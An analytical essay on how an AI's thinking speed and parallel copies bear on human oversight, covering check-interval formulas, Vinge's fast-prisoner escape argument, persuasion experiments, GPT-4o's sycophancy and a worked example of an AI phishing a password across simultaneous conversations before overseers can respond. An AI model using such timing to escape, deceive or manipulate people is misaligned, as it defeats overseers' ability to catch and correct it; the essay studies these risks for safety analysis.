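Keeping the program off faster hardware is probably the hardest of these to guarantee, because it depends on what thieves and future owners do as well as on the present operator. Running the program on a medium that nobody can speed up would help only if no copy could run on ordinary computers.

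The overseers have more control over how often they look. In the worst case, a problem starts just after a check, so they need:

time between checks + response delay < thinking time ÷ r + waiting time

If overseers check on the AI only at intervals, the response delay starts when they look. Suppose the shortest dangerous plan takes an hour of thought at human speed and no waiting. If the AI thinks at a thousandth of human speed (r = 0.001), that hour lasts almost 42 days, so a monthly check would be enough if the overseers could understand the problem and act within a week. At r = 0.01 it lasts just over four days, and they would have to check every three days and act within a day.

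## What could a fast system do between two turns of a conversation?

Every time a person stops to read a reply, think and type an answer, the system at the other end has time to work. How much it can do depends on its speed ratio, r, and on the turn cycle, c, which is how long the person takes:

thinking time per turn = r × c

A short typed exchange might have a turn cycle of 30 seconds. In speech, the gap between speakers is about 200 milliseconds, while an email reply may take a day.

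| Speed ratio r | 200-millisecond pause | 30-second turn cycle | One-day turn cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 days |
| 100 | 20 seconds | 50 minutes | 100 days |
| 1,000 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 8.3 hours | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3 days | 347 days | 2,700 years |

A person with five minutes could reread the conversation and choose their words carefully, and with 8.3 hours they could spend a working day on every reply. Over 20 turns, a system at r = 1,000 would have 167 hours of thinking time, about a month of full-time work, during a chat that lasted ten minutes for the user. The user couldn't tell, because each reply could still appear instantly.

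The figures for speech are minimums, since a system can also think while the person is talking. If someone speaks for ten seconds, a system at r = 1,000 has nearly three hours to think, although for most of that time it has heard only part of the sentence. In a written conversation, a system can lengthen the turn cycle by writing longer replies. A 500-word reply takes about two minutes to read, which gives the system about 33 hours of thinking time at r = 1,000.

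### A prisoner a million times faster than the guards

Vinge used this kind of arithmetic to argue that nobody could confine a much faster mind. He was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer who expected that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results before using them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he writes, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

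The prisoner in this example is no cleverer than the masters, so the argument depends on time alone. At r = 1,000,000, a year of thought takes 31.5 seconds, and five years take under three minutes. If the masters took two hours and 48 minutes to respond to a problem, as OpenAI did in the case described earlier, the prisoner would have about 320 years to think.

But Vinge assumes that more thinking is what the prisoner needs. Extra time doesn't help if no way out exists, or if finding one means trying something in the outside world. The prisoner can't be sure that advice will persuade the masters without sending it, and each 30-second exchange means a 347-day wait for the prisoner. A plan that needed ten exchanges would take the prisoner almost ten years. Although the masters can't control how much the prisoner thinks between messages, they can limit the number of messages and could end the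 plan at any point by not answering.

Vinge also expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge suggests that a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, or about a day of outside time at this speed. Either limit would come too late to protect the masters if the prisoner needed only a few years to escape.

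### How much could a fast mind learn from a short message?

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short story in which humanity is the fast mind. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which form a single picture from another universe. The next picture comes ten years later. People spend half a billion years working out the aliens' physics and psychology, persuading them to provide an internet connection, and using it to gain power in their world. Only three days pass for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

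Those figures imply a speed ratio of about 60 billion, far above even the mistaken figure of ten million discussed earlier. Yudkowsky also makes the fast side a civilisation with an average IQ of 140, so speed is not its only advantage.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that people greatly underestimate how much an ideal reasoner could learn from a few observations. He claims that a superintelligence that followed the laws of probability exactly would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. In theory, one bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, and nobody comes near that limit. At one bit per character, a 20-word reply contains about 100 bits, which is enough in principle to single out one possibility from about 10<sup>30</sup>.

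titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, disputed the claim about the apple in 2023. Extra frames soon stop adding anything, because frame 21 mostly repeats the first 20. Gravity also acts between two apples, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, so no amount of thought about the video could separate the two. Henry Cavendish managed to measure such a force only by building special equipment that included a 160-kilogram ball. titotal illustrated the essay with a picture of an apple and one of grass, then revealed that both came from computer graphics programs whose code contained no theory of gravity like Newton's or Einstein's. A reader who deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

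Yudkowsky's plot partly supports this objection. After the first picture, the civilisation's scientists spend ten years unable to decide between two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, settle the question. After the third picture, the scientists have to make major revisions to the winning theory.

A system waiting for someone's reply is in the position of those scientists between pictures, except that it starts with far more knowledge. A language model has already read an enormous amount of human writing, and titotal accepts that a real AI would be much less restricted than one that had seen only two images. A long pause would let the system draw on more of what it already knows about people in general, but it would help much less with facts this particular person hasn't revealed.

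### How many turns ahead could it plan?

Suppose that a person might plausibly respond in ten ways at each turn, and that the system needs one second of thinking time to consider each response. Looking one turn ahead means considering ten responses, looking two turns ahead means a hundred, and so on. The number of turns it can cover is therefore:

turns ahead = log(thinking time ÷ time per response) ÷ log(responses per turn)

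If a system thinks 1,000 times faster than the person it is talking to (r = 1,000), a 30-second turn cycle gives it 30,000 seconds of thinking time, enough to plan about 4.5 turns ahead. At r = 1,000,000 it has 30 million seconds, enough to plan about 7.5 turns ahead, so a thousandfold increase in speed adds only three turns.

The result depends heavily on the number of responses:

| Responses per turn | Turns ahead at r = 10 | At r = 1,000 | At r = 1,000,000 |
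|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 24.8 |

The row for 100 would apply if the system also compared ten things it could say, each with ten possible responses. The rows for two and three would apply if it could ignore most responses or treat several as equivalent. For example, "yes", "sure" and "go ahead" may all lead to the same next step.

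Good judgement makes this kind of pruning possible, and chess programs rely on it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a program that combines a small neural network with a search. The network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. The search explores one line of play after another, preferring moves that have worked well so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. If a move wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply, the search shifts effort to safer moves. A chess player typically has around 35 legal moves, so 100,000 searches could cover every line only about three moves deep, counting both players' moves. The program can look much further ahead because it concentrates on promising lines.

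A conversational system wouldn't need a complete plan either, because after each message it can start a new search from what the person actually said.

However, a chess program can list every legal move, whereas a system in conversation has to guess what a person might say. If its list of ten guesses includes the actual response 90% of the time, the conversation will still be within the plan 66% of the time after four turns and 48% after seven. A faster system can plan more turns ahead, but those extra turns are the ones it is least likely to need. It also can't correct a mistaken view of the person while it waits, because it gets no new information. At r = 1,000,000, it could spend 347 days elaborating on a guess that the next message disproves.

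### Does more time make a mind better?

Vinge doubted that even a very fast dog would reach any human insight, but he added in the original text of his essay that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. On this view, the value of extra time depends on how the mind works as well as how long it runs.

This is easiest to measure in chess. Braun played one program at five levels of search against Stockfish, a strong chess program, with 100 games per match. The results are in Elo rating points, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

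| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase added less than a third as many points as the increase from 100 to 1,000. Part of this decline may be an artefact, because Braun ran several searches at once at the two highest levels, and each had to choose its path without the others' results. The program still improved at every level, and a gain of 137 points means scoring about 69% against the slower version.

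Over a longer period, from 1957 to 2019, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess programs. Program design also improved in those years, so the figure probably overstates what time alone can do. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) reports that searching one move deeper adds about 200 points, and explains the steady progress of chess programs in the same way as the conversation estimate above. Computers became exponentially faster, but the number of possible lines of play also grows exponentially with depth, so the programs improved only linearly.

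Conversation has more in common with Fog of War chess, a variant in which players can't see most of their opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports matches in which a program called Obscuro played itself, with one side given twice as much time as the other, over 10,000 games per comparison. The side with more time scored 56.4% with an eighth of a second per move against a sixteenth, and 52.3% with four seconds against two. The gains from six doublings, or 64 times as much thinking time, add up to about 207 Elo points.

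Language models also gain from thinking longer, but how much depends on the type of question. *GIM* (2026) compared models at different settings for how much they reason before answering, and calculated their ability on a scale based on which questions they got right. Going from the low to the medium setting raised logical reasoning by 0.31 and quantitative reasoning by 0.37, and going from medium to high added another 0.26 and 0.22. For world knowledge, going from medium to high added only 0.12 or 0.13, which makes sense because reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

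Beyond some point, more reasoning can make answers worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then becomes unstable and falls as the model starts to repeat itself. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that each extra stretch of reasoning helps less than the one before, and that long reasoning is associated with models abandoning correct answers. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes useful extra reasoning from reasoning that is redundant or harmful. However, *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models think longer about harder problems, so answers that took longer reasoning would be wrong more often even if the extra thinking did no damage.

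Some problems need a very long time. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested a method that lets a model reason for up to 128,000 tokens on 30 problems from a US mathematics competition, with 128 attempts at each. It found several problems that the model rarely solved with short reasoning but solved reliably with very long reasoning. At the 41 tokens a second that OpenAI's agents averaged, 128,000 tokens take 52 minutes. A model would have to be about 100 times faster to generate them within a 30-second turn cycle.

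### More time on longer jobs

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what AI agents do with extra time on real work. They asked three agents to work on each of 222 tasks, including programming, office work and research, for three different lengths of time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Scores were the same at the longest and shortest times for nearly two thirds of the tasks, and higher at the longest for only 23 to 25%. The agent that used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the time instructions most closely, working about 12 times longer when asked to, but its score rose on only 23% of tasks.

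The agents often had nothing useful left to do. In 74 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent spent the end of the period rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it slept after appearing to finish. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, had an answer after 20 and then kept checking the clock until the time was up. On another task, more time helped Fable, which scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

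These results suggest that making a current agent 16 times faster would not help it do better within a fixed deadline on most ordinary tasks. They don't show that extra time is useless to an AI, because a task that an agent solves in the shortest period can't earn a higher score in a longer one. Each agent also attempted each task only once per period, so some of the changes are due to chance.

In 2024, people seemed to make better use of long periods than AI systems did. *RE-Bench*, a set of seven research tasks in machine learning, compared agents with 61 human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours per task, but the experts scored slightly higher with eight hours. Models have since changed so much that this comparison is mainly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's records of later runs, gives a success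 rate of 7% for OpenAI's o1, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates measure only whether runs succeeded, so it's unclear from them whether experts would still gain more than agents from additional hours.

Agents look less capable in newer tests of research ability. In *ResearchGym* (2026), they occasionally matched or beat the best human results, but their average runs were much worse. On one task, the best of three runs scored 80.4 and the average was 30.8. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents had to improve other models by working on those models' training data. One agent spent almost nine hours and $157 to score 5.6%, and another spent $300 to score 9%.

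Much of the time goes into approaches that fail. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) calculated that 59% of the tokens agents wrote on the RE-Bench tasks, and 90% of the money, went into dead ends. Human researchers follow many dead ends too, and a faster system would reach the end of each one sooner. The waste matters more if the system can't recognise a failure without outside help. A chess program or a programmer can test an idea immediately, but someone preparing for a difficult conversation has to wait for the other person to respond.

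### What today's systems do between turns

Most chatbots do nothing while the person reads or types. Even a model that reasons before it replies starts only when a message arrives and stops when it has answered, so the person has to wait while it reasons.

| Type of system | When it works | Does it work while the person is silent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, including a reasoning model | After each message arrives | Only until it has replied |
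| Voice model that processes while listening | While the person speaks, and until it has replied | Only until it has replied |
| System using sleep-time compute | Between messages as well as after them | Yes |
| Background agent | Until it finishes the job or someone stops it | Yes |

A voice model that processes speech as it arrives can start preparing a reply before the speaker has finished, much as people do. At r = 10, a ten-second question gives it 100 seconds of thinking time, compared with two seconds from the pause alone. But it may have to discard some of this work if the sentence ends unexpectedly.

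*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to use the time between messages. The model receives some material, such as a document or a body of code, before anyone asks about it. It guesses likely questions, works out what could help answer them, and stores the results as notes. When a question arrives, it can use the notes to answer with less thinking.

To test this, Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into a setup, which the model sees first, and a question, which comes later. In one problem, the setup describes a game in which two players take turns removing one or four counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The question asks for how many pile sizes up to 2,024 the second player can force a win. From the rules alone, a model can already work out that the second player wins when the number of counters leaves a remainder of zero or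 two on division by five, so once the question arrives it only has to count those pile sizes.

Models that prepared this way needed about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on another. If people asked ten questions about the same material, the average cost per answer fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming tokens cost ten times as much when someone is waiting.

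The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the material. In terms of the planning estimate, this means looking one turn ahead when there are few plausible responses. On a software task, preparation saved at most about a third of the tokens. When models could think for a long time after the question arrived, they sometimes did slightly better without notes, possibly because the notes contained distractions. Five sets of notes generally helped more than ten. Lin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may make better use of the time.

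Background agents do the most between turns, because a person can give them a job and leave. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko requested some 60-hour runs. The agents used timestamps in their own records to estimate fairly accurately how long they had been working. Without the timestamps, their estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 5.4. A system without access to a clock would therefore struggle to judge how much of a pause it had left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also cite an investigation of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end.

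Long jobs give a model more thinking time between turns without making it faster. If someone gives an agent a task in the evening and looks at the result eight hours later, the time between turns is 960 times as long as in a 30-second exchange. An agent working at human speed then has eight hours of thinking time, nearly as much as a system at r = 1,000 would have in 30 seconds.

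## What changes when one system talks with many people at once?

A reader who commented on Critch's slow-motion essay described two advantages that a very fast AI would have even if it were no cleverer than a person. It could talk with thousands of people in parallel, giving each its full attention, and it could consider every sentence from several angles and look things up online while seeming to answer at once. The reader suggested that this might be enough to organise a revolution by telephone. If the AI failed to impress someone, it could hang up and call someone else, and people would take longer to realise what it was doing because it would give each of them a different pretext.

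Another participant found the story unconvincing because it depended on too many people cooperating. Others replied that an AI could work a thousand jobs at once under a thousand names and use the earnings to hire people for anything that required a body. One comment described the advantage as thinking 1,000 times faster or pretending to be 1,000 different people. These are alternatives, because a single mind at that speed can't do both.

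### Dividing one mind's attention

A mind that does one piece of thinking at a time has to share its thinking time among everyone it talks with. If it talks with n people, each of them gets:

thinking time per person per turn = r × c ÷ n

As before, r is the speed ratio and c is the turn cycle.

| People (n) | r = 10, 30-second turns | r = 1,000, 30-second turns | r = 1,000, one-day turns |
|---|---|---|---|
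| 1 | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 2.7 years |
| 100 | 3 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 30 seconds | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 86 seconds |

When the number of people equals the speed ratio r, each person gets one turn cycle of thought. At r = 1,000, the mind can hold 1,000 ordinary chats and spend as long on each turn as the person at the other end does, but it has no time left to consider each sentence from several angles. To give 5,000 people five minutes of thought per turn in a quick chat, it would need an r of 50,000. Email requires far less speed because the turns are so long. At r = 1,000, the mind could write daily to a million people and spend almost a minute and a half on each message.

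These figures assume that switching between conversations takes no time. Suppose the mind needs ten seconds of thinking time to recall who someone is and what they last said. With 1,000 people, that takes a third of each person's 30 seconds of thinking time, and with 3,000 people it takes all the thinking time each person gets. Messages also don't arrive evenly. If all 1,000 people reply at the same moment, the last of them waits about 30 seconds for an answer.

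A chess master giving a simultaneous exhibition has the same problem. The master walks along a row of boards, making one move at each. With 30 boards and ten seconds per move, a round takes five minutes, so every opponent has five minutes for a move and the master has ten seconds. Masters usually win most of these games because they are much better players. The AI in the comment is no better than the people it talks with, so it would need its speed just to keep up with them.

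When a system divides its thinking time among more people, the quality of its replies may fall less than proportionally, because extra thinking brings diminishing gains, as in Braun's chess experiments. A system with hours to spare for each reply could talk with more people and lose little quality, while one with only seconds would get noticeably worse.

### Copies remove the limit

An AI system can avoid sharing its attention by running more copies. With m copies, each person gets:

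thinking time per person per turn = m × r × c ÷ n, up to a maximum of r × c

The maximum applies because one reply is mostly a single chain of thought, and a second copy can't do much to speed it up. With one copy per person, everyone gets the maximum. A thousand copies at r = 10 can give each of 1,000 people five minutes of thought in a 30-second turn, ten times as much as one mind at r = 1,000 could if it were shared among them. Even copies that think no faster than people could hold 1,000 ordinary conversations at once.

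The parallel-conversation scenario therefore depends much more on throughput than on speed, and it is already happening. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users. If each of them chatted for half an hour a week, about 1.5 million conversations would be under way at any moment. The company can give each conversation as much computing power as it is willing to pay for.

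These numbers measure how many conversations a system holds at once, but not whether it coordinates them. A telephone network also carries millions of conversations without having a plan for the people talking. Whether an AI system can pursue a single plan across its conversations depends on what information passes between its copies.

### Are many copies one agent?

*Agent level parallelism*, an essay on LessWrong, imagines a researcher whose emulated brain runs 1,000 times faster than a human one. To this researcher, every experiment seems to take far longer than before. An AI waiting for a person's reply is in much the same position. The essay suggests that several agents, each pursuing one topic, might be faster than one agent that switches between topics, if switching is as hard for them as it is for people. It also suggests that the group can then naturally be seen as a single agent,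 since in principle each member could know everything the others know.

In practice, sharing everything requires a lot of reading. If 1,000 copies each write a 100-word note after every turn, each copy has 100,000 words to read, which would take a person almost seven hours at 250 words a minute. To finish within a 30-second turn cycle, a copy would have to read 800 times as fast as a person and do nothing else. With 10,000 copies, that rises to 8,000 times as fast. Language models read faster than they write, but the total amount of reading still grows with the square of the number of copies. A large group would need some copies to summarise for the rest.

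Today's copies can be connected in several ways:

| What the copies share | What passes from one conversation to another | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Nothing | Similar behaviour in every conversation |
| A memory of one user | Facts about that user | Continuity with one person over months |
| Training on users' reactions | A general tendency, once the next version is ready | More of whatever users rewarded |
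| A common store of notes | Anything that a copy writes down and another reads | Reuse of an argument that worked |
| Direct messages | Anything, within seconds | Dividing up a job and adjusting the plan as it proceeds |

When copies share only their weights, each works from its own context, the text of its own conversation, and has no information about the others. They might still act alike, and could even follow the same plan if each independently worked it out from the same starting point. But a copy would have no way to find out whether another had already succeeded or been caught.

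Copies that share storage or message each other directly can pursue one goal together, and it becomes reasonable to call them a single agent. Companies can't assume that copies are separate just because they were designed to be, as OpenAI discovered from the message board its agents used before the Hugging Face attack.

Stopping one conversation ends its plan if the copies are separate, but if they share notes, another copy can continue it. However, shared notes give overseers a single place to look for the plan and a connection they can cut.

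### One update to GPT-4o

A single change to a model can affect all its copies, even if they don't communicate. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model seeks human approval by exploiting the quirks of the people judging it, rather than by giving better answers. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

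The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased it further because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

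The ratings show how a system can learn from many conversations even when its copies never communicate. Each thumbs-up came from one person in one chat, but training combined them into a tendency that appeared in everyone's chats. No copy needed a plan to win people over, and OpenAI did not intend the result.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Its standard tests looked good too, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted well, a decision it later called wrong.

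The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched the results and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The model's thinking speed had little to do with this. OpenAI took two days to recognise a pattern that was present in a huge number of conversations from the start. A flattering answer looks harmless in a single chat, and may even be what the user wanted, so the problem was much easier to see across many conversations than in one.

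### How persuasive is one conversation?

The revolution in the comment would need an AI that could change people's minds as well as reach them. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

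In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a person or an AI, without knowing which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so that the researchers could separate persuasion from other causes of change.

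The researchers gave the models a strategy from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study in *Science* by some of the same researchers. That study found that models shifted political attitudes most when they were instructed to provide information, and that conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
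|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models shifted agreement by about 13 points on average. The debaters were less persuasive than the AI models, even though they had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. No human persuader had an individual estimate higher than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

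A fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants chatted with an AI or with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. These sums are small, so the result may not apply to decisions that cost people more.

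### Writing speed and persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people could catch up. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of practice with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The debaters then made more factual claims, but their results improved by only one point, which could have been chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

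The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep its replies to about 55 words. Those limits were close to the debaters' own pace. They had taken about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, which is 34 words a minute. Without the limits, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second.

This is direct evidence that a speed advantage can matter in conversation. When slowed to a human writing speed, the AI was only as persuasive as the best people. The researchers slowed it by making it wait, which gave it more time per reply. So its advantage came from being able to say a lot quickly, rather than from the careful consideration of every sentence that the reader of Critch's essay imagined.

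The number of claims seems to explain most of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, while accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making more false claims than usual.

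The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers shortened the replies and delayed them at the same time, so it's unclear how much each change mattered. They also prevented everyone from pasting text. In a real campaign, a person could send long, prepared answers almost as quickly as an AI, so some of the AI's lead may be due to the rules of the experiment. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, who might have listened differently to a friend or their own doctor.

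### How long does the effect last?

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, they found no remaining effect from either the AI or the human persuaders after about four and a half months.

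A lasting change of 1.9 points from one short chat is small but notable. Earlier follow-ups, including the one in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had covered only a month or two. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the original effect or add to it, which matters a great deal for chatbots because people return to them.

Opinions and actions can also respond to different things. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. The imagined revolutionary would need people to act, so a shift of several points on a questionnaire is weak evidence of whether its plan would work.

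### The effect of scale

In these experiments, an AI conversation moved opinions nearly twice as far as one with a professional canvasser. The difference in how many conversations each can hold is far larger. The canvassers had each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 10,000 copies of a model could hold that many in 14 minutes.

The AI's conversations also cost far less. The canvassers in the study earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33. The AI wrote around 1,800 words, or 2,400 tokens, in a typical conversation, which would cost 24 cents even at a high price of $100 per million tokens. An AI half as persuasive as the canvassers would still shift far more opinions for the same money, if it could find people willing to talk to it.

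That condition is hard to meet outside a study. The participants were paid volunteers, and few people would otherwise give 14 minutes to an unknown caller trying to change their mind about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that for mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness. They also note that platforms' identity checks would keep some systems from reaching their targets. A chatbot that people already use every day has much less trouble getting their attention than a new one.

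Talking with many people at once multiplies a system's effect and also gives it more chances to find someone who will agree. Suppose an AI is trying to get a password that only one employee in a thousand would give away. Its chance of success is 0.1% in a single conversation, but 63% over 1,000 conversations. The same calculation applies to the people who oversee the AI. If any one of several reviewers can approve an action, the AI needs to convince only the most easily persuaded.

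Talking with many people at once can also show a system what works. While a fast system waits for one person's reply, its other conversations give it new evidence that it couldn't get just by thinking longer. Suppose one opening line succeeds with 10% of people and another with 12%. To detect that difference reliably, a persuader has to try each line on about 3,800 people. That would take a canvasser most of a career, but 10,000 copies of the system with shared notes could do it in a single round of conversations.

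*Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on how AI might persuade people, gives the example of an AI that encourages patients to exercise. The AI could adjust its messages to each patient using what it had learned from all the others, and it might talk with more patients than even the most experienced doctor. It could also contact each patient as often as proved most effective and would never tire.

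A system that talks with many people at once doesn't learn everything faster. It could discover in 14 minutes which argument people accept immediately, but it would have to wait ten months to discover which one they still accept ten months later. It might therefore learn to produce quick agreement that doesn't last, much as GPT-4o learned to produce answers that users liked at the time.

A system can also tell different people different things. *Artificial Influence* notes that AI systems can play different roles, so the same model could appear to one person as a colleague and to another as a customer. An old chess trick shows the advantage this can give. A novice plays two masters at once, taking White against one and Black against the other, and copies each master's moves onto the other board. The masters are in effect playing each other, so the novice is certain to score one point out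 of two without knowing anything about chess. The trick works because the novice sees both boards while each master sees only one. An AI that advised both sides in a negotiation could have the same advantage.

### Many listeners are many witnesses

The chess trick fails as soon as the masters talk to each other, and any large deception has the same weakness. Among 1,000 people, almost 500,000 pairs could compare what they were told. If each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting something suspicious, the chance that nobody does is 37% with 1,000 people and less than 0.005% with 10,000.

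In the password example, suppose that 1% of the employees who refuse also report the attempt. If the AI approaches employees one at a time and the first report ends the attempt, it has only about a 9% chance of getting the password before it is reported. Talking to more people can therefore be a serious disadvantage for a system that has to work in secret.

Talking with many people at once changes this result, because the AI can approach everyone before anybody has time to act on a report. With 1,000 simultaneous conversations, about ten employees would report the AI, but it would still have its 63% chance of success in the first 14 minutes. If overseers needed two hours and 48 minutes to respond, as OpenAI did in the case described earlier, the AI could complete 12 rounds, reaching 12,000 different people, and would almost certainly succeed. Witnesses therefore protect people best against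 plans that take longer than overseers need to respond, as a revolution surely would.

Witnesses also have to notice that something is wrong. Encouragingly, people did notice with GPT-4o. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), OpenAI withdrew the update after widespread reports that the model was excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. But the users who tried the model before its release had mostly liked it, and people are less likely to complain about a system that pleases them.

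People who check records of the conversations can find what the listeners miss. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the factual claims from persuaders' messages and check them against the web. The software detected differences in accuracy that the participants hadn't noticed. A company could similarly search its own model's conversations for promises that contradict one another. This works only if the conversations pass through systems that somebody monitors. One reader of Critch's essay thought an AI running a secret campaign would first need private channels, which it could get only by deceiving its operators or escaping from them.

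Shared weights make the overseers' work easier too. If one copy behaves badly in a test, the others probably would in the same situation, so overseers can learn about millions of conversations by studying a few. They can also correct every copy at once. OpenAI removed much of GPT-4o's sycophancy with a single change to its instructions, whereas an employer whose 10,000 sales staff flattered customers would have to retrain them all. An AI could vary its behaviour from person to person to make it harder to recognise, but it would then have more stories to keep consistent.

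Other AI systems will also compete for the same people. Someone who has already spent 14 minutes with one persuasive chatbot may not have time for a second, and the second may argue the opposite. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test what happens when both sides use AI, but they point out that competition is a less reliable safeguard if rival campaigns rent their models from the same few companies, because those companies can decide which positions the models will argue for. Opposing campaigns that use copies of the same model may also both pass on any hidden bias it has.

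## Which parts of the world do not speed up with the AI?

Concrete hardens at the same pace however fast an AI thinks, and people still take a day to answer an email. An AI that depends on such things has to wait, so it can't carry out most plans as quickly as it can think of them. But plans that use only computers involve much less waiting, and competition gives people a reason to remove slow human steps from other plans.

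### Ten million years in one

Critch's slow-motion essay contains the strongest version of the speed argument. AI systems running at ten million times human speed would gain ten million years of experience in a year. To them, people would seem as still as plants or rocks, and easy to take apart for fuel or carbon. He expected a digital civilisation to show humans as little regard as humans show wildlife.

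Critch used this picture because people kept asking him for a single story of how AI could go wrong. When he told one, they thought of a way to prevent it and stopped worrying. He had tried the comparison on about 30 people and shown the film to half of them. He thought those who saw it spent longer coming up with dangers of their own. That suggests the film is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the picture of AI is accurate.

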